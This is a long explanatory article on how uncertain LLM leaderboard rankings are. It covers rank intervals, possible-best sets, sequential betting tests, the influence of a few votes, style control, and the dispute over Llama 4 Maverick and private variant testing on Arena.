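Bootstrap intervals on ranks can be too narrow when models are tied. Suppose ten models have the same true score. Their observed scores will still differ by chance, so one comes first and another comes last. The bootstrap resamples these data, so it treats the chance differences as real and adds more random variation to them. The model that came first stays near the top in most of the new samples and almost never comes last, so its interval might run from 1 to 6. A correct interval would run from 1 to 10, because all ten models are tied.

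Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the gaps that luck produces between tied models and the variation between bootstrap samples by the same proportion.

Neuhof and Benjamini used simulations to measure how often each model's interval contained its true rank, aiming for between 90% and 98%. They created tests with 10 or 30 models and 10 or 200 scores per model, and they varied the amount of noise and how closely the models' results were related. In some tests they made a share of the models exactly equal, and they required each tied model's interval to contain every place that its group occupied. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of settings.

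With ties, average coverage was 0.661 for the bootstrap intervals and 0.984 for the pairwise method's intervals. Without ties, it was 0.984 and 0.999. The bootstrap did worse with more models. With ties, a 95% target and unrelated results, its coverage was between 0.71 and 0.77 for ten models and about 0.57 for thirty. Increasing the number of scores per model from 10 to 200 raised these figures only slightly.

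Part of the shortfall comes from the strict definition of success. If two models differ by a tiny amount, each has only one true rank, and an interval succeeds if it contains that rank. But several models at the top of a leaderboard often differ by little compared with the noise, so the simulation with ties is more relevant. Its result is also a reason to be careful with the bootstrap shares that Xu and colleagues calculated for SWE-bench Verified. A model that came first in 30.5% of the bootstrap samples does not have a 30.5% chance of being the best, because the original sample may have overstated its performance.

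The pairwise method is more conservative than it needs to be, which makes its intervals wider. In one setting with ten models, ten scores each and no ties, its intervals spanned 3.8 places on average, compared with 2.1 for the bootstrap.

### Which models could be the best

People who care only about first place need a possible-best set rather than an interval for every rank. The set is a list of models that contains the true best one with a stated probability.

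Shanti Gupta developed a method called subset selection in the 1950s and 1960s. It keeps every model whose score is within a certain distance of the highest score. Gupta chose the distance so that the set would include the best model at least, for example, 95% of the time. The distance depends on the standard errors and the number of models, so the set is large when the data are poor.

For the top ten models in November, one set of candidates for first place excludes any model that another leads by a z of more than 2.54, the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for nine rivals. This leaves Carbon, Argon and Neon. Muse Wonder is excluded by less than a point, and would be included using the score on Arena's own page, which was one point higher. Strictly, the correction should cover all 426 rivals, because the ten models were chosen after seeing the scores. That raises the threshold to 3.68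 and adds Muse Wonder, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 to the set.

Jason Hsu extended this idea in the 1980s by putting an interval on the distance between each model and the best of the others. With the same correction for nine rivals, Carbon is between 7.5 points behind and 21.5 points ahead of its best rival. Neon is at most 3.4 points ahead of its best rival. These intervals are more informative than a list of names because they limit how far the chosen model could be behind the best one. If Carbon is not the best of the ten, the best model would be expected to win only about 51% of votes against it.

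Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published another approach in 2011, the model confidence set, which economists use to compare forecasting models. The analyst starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the analyst removes the model that looks worst and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining models are the possible-best set. The guarantee holds for large samples, and as with Gupta's method, uninformative data leave a large set.

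All three approaches assume that the analyst looks at the data only once. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos, Schulz and Ziegel published a version in 2026 that remains valid when the analyst checks the results repeatedly. According to Khosravi and Huo, this version identifies which models may be the best but gives no information about the other ranks.

### The effect of repeated looks

Arena updates its table repeatedly as votes come in. Labs and journalists can check it whenever they like, and they are most likely to act on it when a new model has just moved ahead. The usual 95% guarantee applies only to a single look, after an amount of data chosen in advance. Every further look adds another chance of error, and people who stop when the result seems decisive tend to stop when it is misleading by chance.

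Khosravi and Huo ran 5,000 simulations of six models that each got 60.2% of questions right in the long run. In each simulation, the models answered 2,000 questions, and the researchers calculated rank intervals with Holm's procedure at 200 evenly spaced points. Since the models were equal, any claim that one was better than another was false.

With a single planned look at the data, the intervals contained a false claim in 3.3% or 3.6% of runs, depending on the test used for each pair. With 200 looks, they contained at least one false claim in 30% of runs with an exact test and 51% with the more common z-test. When no two models were exactly equal but some differed by only 0.4 percentage points, the error rates were 4.6% and 11.7%.

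The problem may be smaller on real leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo also monitored the 20 leading models from the older leaderboard on six tests, and suitable fixed-sample methods produced false claims in at most 4% of runs. They attribute this to most of the gaps between the models being nonzero. The risk is greatest when several models are nearly equal, which is also when people argue most about which one is first.

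### A betting method that allows repeated looks

Khosravi and Huo's method gives rank intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. It treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

Before seeing any results, the analyst fixes the error rate, a random order for the questions and a list of bet sizes. The default bet sizes are 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of the gambler's money.

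**Betting on each pair.** For every ordered pair of models, five gamblers start with one unit of money each and bet that the first model will do better than the second on the next question. Each gambler stakes their own fixed share of their money every time. If a gambler who stakes 25% backs model A against model B, their money grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. The gamblers' average wealth measures the evidence that A is better than B.

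If A is not better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the average wealth has an expected value of at most 1, whatever stopping rule the gamblers use. If they stop as soon as the average wealth reaches 20, the chance of it ever doing so is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected value above 1. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence against equality at the 5% level, however many times the analyst looks.

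In the invented test of 400 questions, A alone was right on 32 and B alone on 24. The average wealth from betting on A would be about 1.15, which is almost no evidence that A is better.

With several models there are many pairs, and some gambler might reach 20 by luck, so the method lists every possible ordering of the models, including those with ties (13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight). If the true ordering is A, then B, then C, the bets on B over A, C over A and C over B should all fail. The analyst averages the wealth from those three bets and permanently removes the ordering if the average ever reaches 20. The true ordering has at most a 5% chance of being removed, even though the models answered the same questions and their results are related.

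A model's rank interval contains every place it holds in the orderings not yet ruled out. If one model has sole first place in all of them, the analyst can name it the best. The analyst can also stop testing a model once its status is clear, without weakening the guarantee.

In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

For a fixed set of questions, Khosravi and Huo adjust the bets to account for the remaining questions. If model A is well ahead with few questions left, model B can catch up only by doing much better on the rest, so the evidence for A builds quickly near the end. With more than about eight models, listing every ordering is impractical, so they use a faster calculation or a shortcut that may establish slightly fewer results.

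The method requires every model to answer the same questions until the analyst drops it. Nobody can add a model partway through, and earlier results can't influence the choice of the next question. With the default bet sizes, the method may also never detect a very small lead, however long the test runs. If two models differ on 14% of questions, as A and B did, this applies to leads of less than about 0.2 percentage points, because even the smallest bets are too large and the gamblers tend to lose their money.

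Most importantly for Arena, the method doesn't work for votes between pairs of answers. It relies on each model having a single average score, which can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Khosravi and Huo point to a method by Gu, Sun, Gang and Xia (2026) that handles these votes. It uses a Bonferroni correction across all ordered pairs, so with Arena's 427 models the wealth for a pair would have to reach about 3.6 million instead of 20. Because wealth can grow exponentially, reaching this threshold, which is about 180,000 times higher, would take only about five times as many votes as testing one pair alone.

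### What an operator can report about first place

The methods above support different claims about the same table. The next table gives each method's claim for November and the number of votes Carbon and Argon would each need before the method could place Carbon above Argon. It assumes that the 7-point gap stays fixed, the models have equal votes, and each score has a margin of about 681/√n points, where n is the model's number of votes.

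| Method | Claim supported in November | Votes needed for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one pair chosen in advance | Carbon is not shown to be ahead of Argon | 19,000 |
| Holm, for one model chosen in advance | Carbon is 1st to 3rd | 19,000 |
| Score intervals that do not overlap | Carbon is 1st to 3rd | 38,000 |
| Possible-best set, ten models | The best is Carbon, Argon or Neon | 32,000 |
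| Possible-best set, 427 models | The best is one of at least six models | 67,000 |
| Holm, all ranks at once, ten models | Carbon is 1st to 4th | 51,000 |
| Holm, all ranks at once, 427 models | Carbon is 1st to at least 10th | 117,000 or more |

Argon already had 27,193 votes and Carbon had 4,262, so the methods that need the fewest votes are feasible, but they apply only if Carbon was chosen before the results came in. An operator who wants to announce whichever model comes out on top needs a possible-best set containing only one model. This takes far fewer votes than guaranteeing every rank on the leaderboard, which would require more votes than any model in the top ten had.

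None of these figures allow for checking the results repeatedly as they come in. In the invented test, if A and B kept getting the same proportions of questions right, a one-sided test with a single planned check would favour A after about 940 questions, while the betting method would need about 3,050. The relative difference is smaller when an analyst is comparing many models, because every method then needs strong evidence. On the older leaderboard, Khosravi and Huo found that after a quarter of the questions, fixed-sample methods established up to 8 percentage points more of the true differences than their own method did. Halfway through, their method matched or beat the best of the others on five of the six tests.

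The share of model pairs that the betting method can put in order depends heavily on the test. Halfway through MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the method had ordered 50% of the truly different pairs among the top 20 models. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,172 questions, it had ordered none. Answering a narrower question takes much less testing. Among 20 simulated models, finding which were in the top three took 22% of a full evaluation, while establishing the whole ranking took 90%.

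Human votes are slower to collect than test answers, and specialised leaderboards have fewer of them. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that in October 2026 the leading model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. They propose supplementing the votes with an AI model's judgments and using the human votes to correct that model's biases. In their simulations, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without reducing precision. Their guarantee, too, applies only at a time chosen in advance.

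## What Arena's intervals leave out

Arena's intervals estimate how much its scores would vary if the same kinds of people sent the same kinds of requests and voted again. They do not account for changes in the site's voters, mix of requests or scoring formula. Any of these changes could put a different model first, and collecting more votes does not remove that uncertainty.

### A few influential votes

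Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove from a dataset to change the leader. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect from a single Bradley-Terry fit. The effect depends mainly on how surprising the vote was, measured as the gap between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. A loss to an equal opponent has a surprise of 0.5, while a loss to a model that should have lost 95% of the time has a surprise of 0.95. Each vote's effect also shrinks as a model collects more votes.

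The researchers sort the votes by their effect on the gap between two models, remove the most influential ones, and fit the scores again, which confirms that the leader changes. Sorting votes individually can miss those that matter only in combination, so the smallest number of removals that would change the leader may be lower than the number they report.

| Dataset | Judges | Votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
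|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

These are older public samples, and the two leaders in the first row were preview versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model, once on packaging Python code and once on ideas for C++ projects. The paper is inconsistent about which preview was ahead, but removing a model's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second.

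The two-vote result mostly shows how close these models were. Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader changed in 23 of those runs. Removing that many votes at random typically changes the gap between two models by about a tenth of the gap's standard error. For the leader to change that often, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. Any of the methods for putting an interval on a rank would have left the order of the two models unresolved.

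The percentages in the table also make the rankings look more fragile than they are, because the totals include votes comparing other models. Carbon's 4,262 votes in November 2026 made up less than 0.05% of Arena's total. If every vote counted equally, removing about 86 of Carbon's wins, which is 2% of its votes and 0.001% of all votes on the site, would erase its 7-point lead over Argon.

Arena's old ranking rule let models with overlapping intervals share first place. On the web development data, one model held first place alone under this rule, but removing 160 of the 10,501 votes was enough to end its sole lead. A lead can therefore be statistically clear and still depend on a small share of the votes.

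Even when intervals are narrow, a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose people cast n votes between two models, with no ties. The leader needs about 1.96√n more wins than losses for its lead to be significant, and removing that many of its wins would erase a lead of that size. With 10,000 votes, this is 196 votes, or 2%. With a million, it is 1,960, or 0.2%. The share falls because more votes make smaller leads significant. The interval allows for random variation, which would almost never remove only votes that favour one side.

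None of this shows that the influential votes were wrong or that the second model deserved to be first. Removing one model's most surprising losses while keeping its rival's is not a fair correction. Rankings can also be fragile without careless voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in a ranking based on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it compared only six models, and larger gaps between them could also explain its robustness.

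### Who votes, and how carefully

The usual intervals also assume that votes are independent, but one person can cast many. Suppose each person cast ten votes involving a model, with a correlation of 0.05 between votes from the same person. The variance of the model's score would be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and a correct interval would be about 20% wider.

Some voters may hardly read the answers. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Other voters may vote dishonestly to help a particular model, and research on manipulation has found that a fairly small number of such votes could change the top ranks. The intervals would look just as precise if votes had been manipulated. Researchers have proposed logins, voting limits and filters for suspicious patterns as defences.

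### Length and formatting

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for this called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The z's measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text, each as a share of the total for both answers. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. Arena estimates the γ's and the models' strengths together, so each strength describes how a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

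Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS scaled each difference to have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival's would win about 56% of the time between equally strong models. That advantage equals 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 26 points that separated first place from tenth in November 2026.

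In August 2024, ChatGPT-4o led on hard prompts without style control, but with style control it shared first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the overall leaderboard, ChatGPT-4o stayed alone in first place with style control, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Style control doesn't always change which model leads. In an Arena table without style control, probably from October 2026, Argon was 10 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and Argon also led the main leaderboard for most of that month.

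The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges that length can correlate with quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning step by step. The regression may then attribute part of the model's quality to length. Some users also value clear formatting, so a ranking that removes its effect is less useful to them. In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted formula the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. The adjusted and unadjusted scores measure different things, and the interval around each covers only its own sampling error. Anyone betting on the leader needs to know which version the bet uses.

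### The mix of requests

Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's strength depend on the request. They used ten tags, such as code, creativity and mathematics, and wrote the strength as

θ(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀x₁₀,

where each x is 1 if the request has that tag and 0 if it does not. Every model has its own β's. The researchers estimated them for ten models from a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, leaving out ties.

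Grok-4 ranked first of the ten models for creative requests and last for complex coding, and both times its 95% rank interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding, with an interval of 1 to 3, and ninth for creative requests, with an interval of 4 to 10. ChatGPT-4o was in the top five for every tag.

The examples above may be somewhat exaggerated, because they are among the most striking of more than a hundred and the 95% guarantee applies to each interval only on its own. The formula also assumes that the effects of tags add up, so a request tagged both "code" and "real world" gets the sum of the two effects. Still, a complete reversal between first and last place is hard to explain by selection alone.

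An overall score averages a model's performance across different kinds of requests, so it depends on what people ask. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points on general chat but trails by 30 on coding. If 30% of requests are about coding, A leads by about 5 points overall, but if 45% are, B leads by about 2.5. More votes would narrow the interval around either result, but they could not determine which mix of requests is right.

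Arena's mix of requests changed in May 2026, when it began counting converted one-model chats, which had longer and harder requests and more coding. Arena noted that the extra votes would tighten its intervals. The added votes also slightly changed what the scores measured.

A leaderboard for one kind of request can be more relevant to a user, but it has fewer votes. In Arena's table for hard English prompts from around November 2026, eight models had rank spreads that included first place, compared with three in its overall table from mid-November. Carbon ranked first in the hard-prompt table, with 1,022 votes and an interval of ±19 points. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses about 5.5% of all prompts, so a model with a typical share of votes from expert prompts would have an interval more than four times as wide there as on the overall leaderboard. Arena says expert prompts separate models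 more sharply, which would make up for some of the lost precision.

### Subjects matter more than wording on MMLU

Tests with right answers have the same problem. Neuhof and Benjamini studied 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 ways of wording the prompt. This gave them 570,000 answers per model. They compared the models in several ways that all produced the same average scores but different standard errors, because

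SE = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of units),

and a unit could be a single answer, a wording or a subject.

The models were clearly separated when the units were single answers or wordings. When the units were subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Because there were fewer subjects than wordings, the researchers repeated the analysis with only 57 wordings, and the ranks were still clear. The models' relative performance therefore varied much more between subjects than between wordings.

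An interval calculated with answers as the units supports a claim about this exact set of questions and wordings. Using subjects as the units instead supports a claim about the average over a wider range of similar subjects, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say one model knows more than another.

### An average task and a new task

Even a precise average may be a poor guide to one new task. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 2 points over 57 subjects, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval for the average lead is 2 ± 1.6 points, so A is clearly ahead on average. But A's lead on one new subject should fall within about 2 ± 11.9 points 95% of the time. If the leads follow a bell curve, B is better on about 37% of subjects. Adding enough subjects could make the interval for the average as narrow as desired,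 but it would hardly change the range for a new subject.

A range of this second sort is called a prediction interval. Neuhof and Benjamini construct one for a model's rank as follows:

1. Calculate a rank interval for the model on each task, using pairwise tests.
2. Sort the best places from these intervals, and separately sort the worst places.
3. Leave out a few of the most extreme values and take the range that remains.

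With 39 tasks and a 10% error rate for this last step, the prediction interval runs from the second-best of the best places to the second-worst of the worst places. If each task's interval has a 5% error rate, the combined error rate is at most 15%, so the prediction interval has at least an 85% chance of containing the model's true rank on a new task.

The method doesn't assume that the ranks follow a bell curve. If the new task comes from the same pool as the old ones, its result is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list, so it will rarely land beyond the values near the ends. The guarantee applies only under that condition, so an accountant can't rely on a prediction interval calculated from school science questions. In simulations, adding more tasks did not make the prediction intervals narrower.

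### A single strength for each model

Models that are good at different things can produce circular preferences, which a single score per model can't represent. Suppose a third of requests are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics. Voters rank the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on writing, and C, A, B on mathematics. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of requests. If each pair meets equally often, the formula gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. With enough votes, the intervals around the scores become tiny, but the prediction is still wrong for every pair.

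First place can then depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. If the developer of B releases a near copy of it, A beats both versions two-thirds of the time and moves from a three-way tie to first place without any change in its own answers. Real leaderboards often include several related models, such as the six from Anthropic in Arena's top ten in November 2026.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested more flexible formulas on about 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 models, of which about a fifth were ties. Some of these formulas assume that voters call a tie when the difference between two answers falls below a threshold, rather than counting a tie as half a win. With one threshold for all pairs of models, the errors in predicting ties were more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary between pairs reduced the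 errors about a hundredfold.

Another extension allows some pairs to be less predictable than others:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((μ_A − μ_B)/√s − η))

Here μ is a model's average strength, s measures how much the difference between the two models varies, and η is the threshold for a tie. With no ties, if A's μ is 0.4 higher than the other model's, A has a 60% chance of winning when s is 1 and a 55% chance when s is 4.

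Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 12 of their formulas. The top models' positions were stable, while lower-ranked models moved more. This is good evidence that first place did not depend much on how the formula handled ties or unpredictable pairs. It doesn't rule out circular preferences, because all of these formulas favour the model with the higher average strength in every pairing. Testing for circular preferences would require comparing the predictions with the actual results for each pair, and pairs of top models on Arena often have few direct votes.

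### From first place to a particular use

Even if none of these problems affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's clear 44-point lead in the public set of Arena votes, that lead would imply a win rate of only about 56% against the runner-up, counting ties as half a win.

If those 44 were scattered at random across all kinds of requests, the leader would be the better choice for everyone. But the differences between coding and creative requests suggest that a model's losses can be concentrated in certain kinds of work. A company that mostly does that kind of work could be better off with the runner-up, even though the leader is clearly first on the leaderboard. Another million votes from the general public would make the leader's rank more certain but would not change which model suits that company.

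## Llama 4 and private testing: what labs do to reach first place

On the first weekend of April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models that anyone could download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the German news report *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* from heise online.

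Testers soon discovered that the version of Maverick on Arena was not the one Meta had released. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles (comparisons between two answers). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

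Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder (2025) noted that many score differences on the leaderboard were marginal, so a drop of 30 places does not necessarily mean a large drop in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models then tracked on an index that combines many tests.

Two different models shared a name, so the problem was not sampling error, and another million votes would only have measured the experimental one more precisely. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account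 may not be first-hand.

Arena responded by changing its rules. A lab that wants a public score before its model's full release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Private variants and Arena's reply

Labs can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the scores privately, and decide which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared soon after the Maverick episode, argues that this practice distorts the ranking. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating after Arena seemed to show visitors one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. Arena responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

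To count the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. They attributed 16 more to Meta on Arena's vision leaderboard. Models can be wrong about who made them, and the period included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had the most reason to test.

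The researchers concluded that Arena had an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any lab could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The counts show which labs used private testing, but not whether Arena refused anyone or whether every lab knew it could test several variants at once. Arena promised to state explicitly in future that labs may do this.

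The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the intervals overlapped and correctly described the gap as ordinary noise. The difference was 17 ± 30 points, and identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The experiment is still relevant because a lab that can choose to publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise even when the models are the same.

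A second experiment used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Their intervals overlap too, but their scores differ by 38 ± 34 points. The higher-scoring version was therefore probably better on Arena, and choosing it would have been partly luck and partly a sound decision.

### The best of several equally good variants

Suppose a lab tests N equally good variants, each with a true score of μ. Each observed score is μ plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error σ. The chance that all N errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single one. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

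c_N σ, where c_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

and φ is the bell curve's density. This average is the winner's curse, in points. For a single variant it is zero.

On Arena, σ is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 11.0 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The last column below gives the chance that the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true score.

| Variants tested | Multiple c_N | Inflation at 1,000 votes each | Inflation at 3,000 votes each | Real coverage of a 95% interval |
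|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 28% |

The first few extra variants raise the multiple the most. But with 27 variants, the published interval has about a 50% chance of missing the true score.

The two sides' estimates were close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper calculates an inflation of 17.7 points, while Arena's simulation gave about 11. The paper uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is always too high. Replacing it with the exact value gives 14, and ties between answers, which make results less variable, could explain part of the remaining difference.

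### Variants that differ

The public argument was mostly about a much larger number, a gain of about 100 points from private testing, which came from an early version of the paper's simulation. The current text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives 100 points for 10. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary, and that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck.

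If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best observed score exceeds the variants' average by c_N √(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. In one of the paper's examples, with 50 variants, 3,000 votes each and a τ of 20 points, the expected gain is 47 points, of which 43 are a truly higher Arena score and 4 are luck.

The paper calls the whole gain a bias that never disappears, however many votes come in. Most of the gain persists because it is real, as Arena says. But nobody outside the labs knows how much their variants differ, so the 20-point figure is only an assumption. A model with a truly higher Arena score isn't necessarily better for other purposes, as Maverick showed. A lab that can test 27 variants also has an advantage over a lab that tests one, whether the gain comes from luck or better selection.

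### What fresh votes do

Votes that arrive after the lab has chosen a variant had no influence on the choice, so their average error is zero. If Arena combines n old votes with m new ones, the remaining inflation is approximately

c_N × 347/√n × n/(n + m).

When a lab picks the highest-scoring of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, selection inflates its score by 13 points. The inflation falls to 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1 after 27,000. Discarding the old votes would remove it immediately, but a score based on 2,000 fresh votes has a margin of error of ±15 points. Arena is right that the effect fades, but it can last through the launch, when most of the publicity happens. Eight points would have been enough to decide first place in November 2026.

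Luck can put a new model first even if its lab tested only one variant. Suppose the established leader has so many votes that its score is almost exact, and a newcomer is truly 10 points worse. The newcomer has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the leader after 1,000 votes, 6% after 3,000, and practically none after 30,000. If ten such newcomers have 1,000 votes each, there is an 86% chance that at least one takes the lead. Newcomers are just as likely to score below their true level, but those results get little publicity.

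### Correcting the winner's score

Economists have the same problem when they try several programmes and adopt the one with the best results. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) show that ordinary estimates for the chosen option are biased upwards, and that its confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated rate. They provide estimates and intervals that remain valid after selection, and apply them to job-training programmes.

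One of their approaches is to calculate how the winner's score would vary across only the samples in which it wins. For Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, with 1527 ± 10 points and a runner-up at 1520, the scores follow a bell curve cut off below 1520. If the two models' scores are independent, the interval changes from 1517–1537 to about 1512–1537. The lower end falls because a somewhat weaker model could have won only with a lucky score. The best estimate falls by less than a point. This corrects for selection among the public models. Correcting for private testing as well would require the scores of the variants that the lab rejected.

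An evaluator can split the questions of a fixed test, which has no stream of fresh votes. Xu and colleagues used half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. On average, the winner's first score was 2.4 percentage points too high. They also estimated the inflation on the full benchmarks. They resampled fewer tasks than the original number, measured how far each resample's winner exceeded its original score, and scaled the result to the full test. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest came from tests with only 50 tasks. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, 0.9 points, applies to the leaders in a February 2026 snapshot, so it is only a rough guide to how inflated the 2025 records were.

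On a fixed test, a lab's variants answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the best one inflates the result less. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. On Arena, however, each variant collects its own votes, so the errors are close to independent and the full multiple applies.

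Nobody outside a lab knows how many variants it tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. Under their main assumptions, the top model's lead on an older public leaderboard would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 variants, but not with the 27 that Meta tested on Arena. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were not significant even if the lab had tried only one variant.

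### Access to data and tuning to the test

Private testing also gives labs data about what Arena's visitors ask and prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates, based on each company's share of battles, that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics gave 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. The current version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, and adding the models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

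The paper also reports that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These are the highest daily rates in samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles, so chance probably inflates them, as it inflates the best of several scores. Arena did not deny the imbalance and said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

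To test the effect of such data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Arena correctly pointed out that an AI model had judged the comparisons, so the experiment did not measure a gain on the live site. However, rankings on the 500-prompt test closely match Arena's. The experiment shows that a lab can tune a model to Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge, but not how much that would raise its Arena score.

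### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's 30 April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows every lab to test multiple variants before release, as capacity permits. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, shares the result privately with the lab, and removes the model. If the lab later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. In 2025, Arena planned to use this label only when a lab tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 policy covers every model tested this way but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

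Since June 2025, Arena has also published a list of retired models. The researchers had counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to visitors, compared with 47 on its official list.

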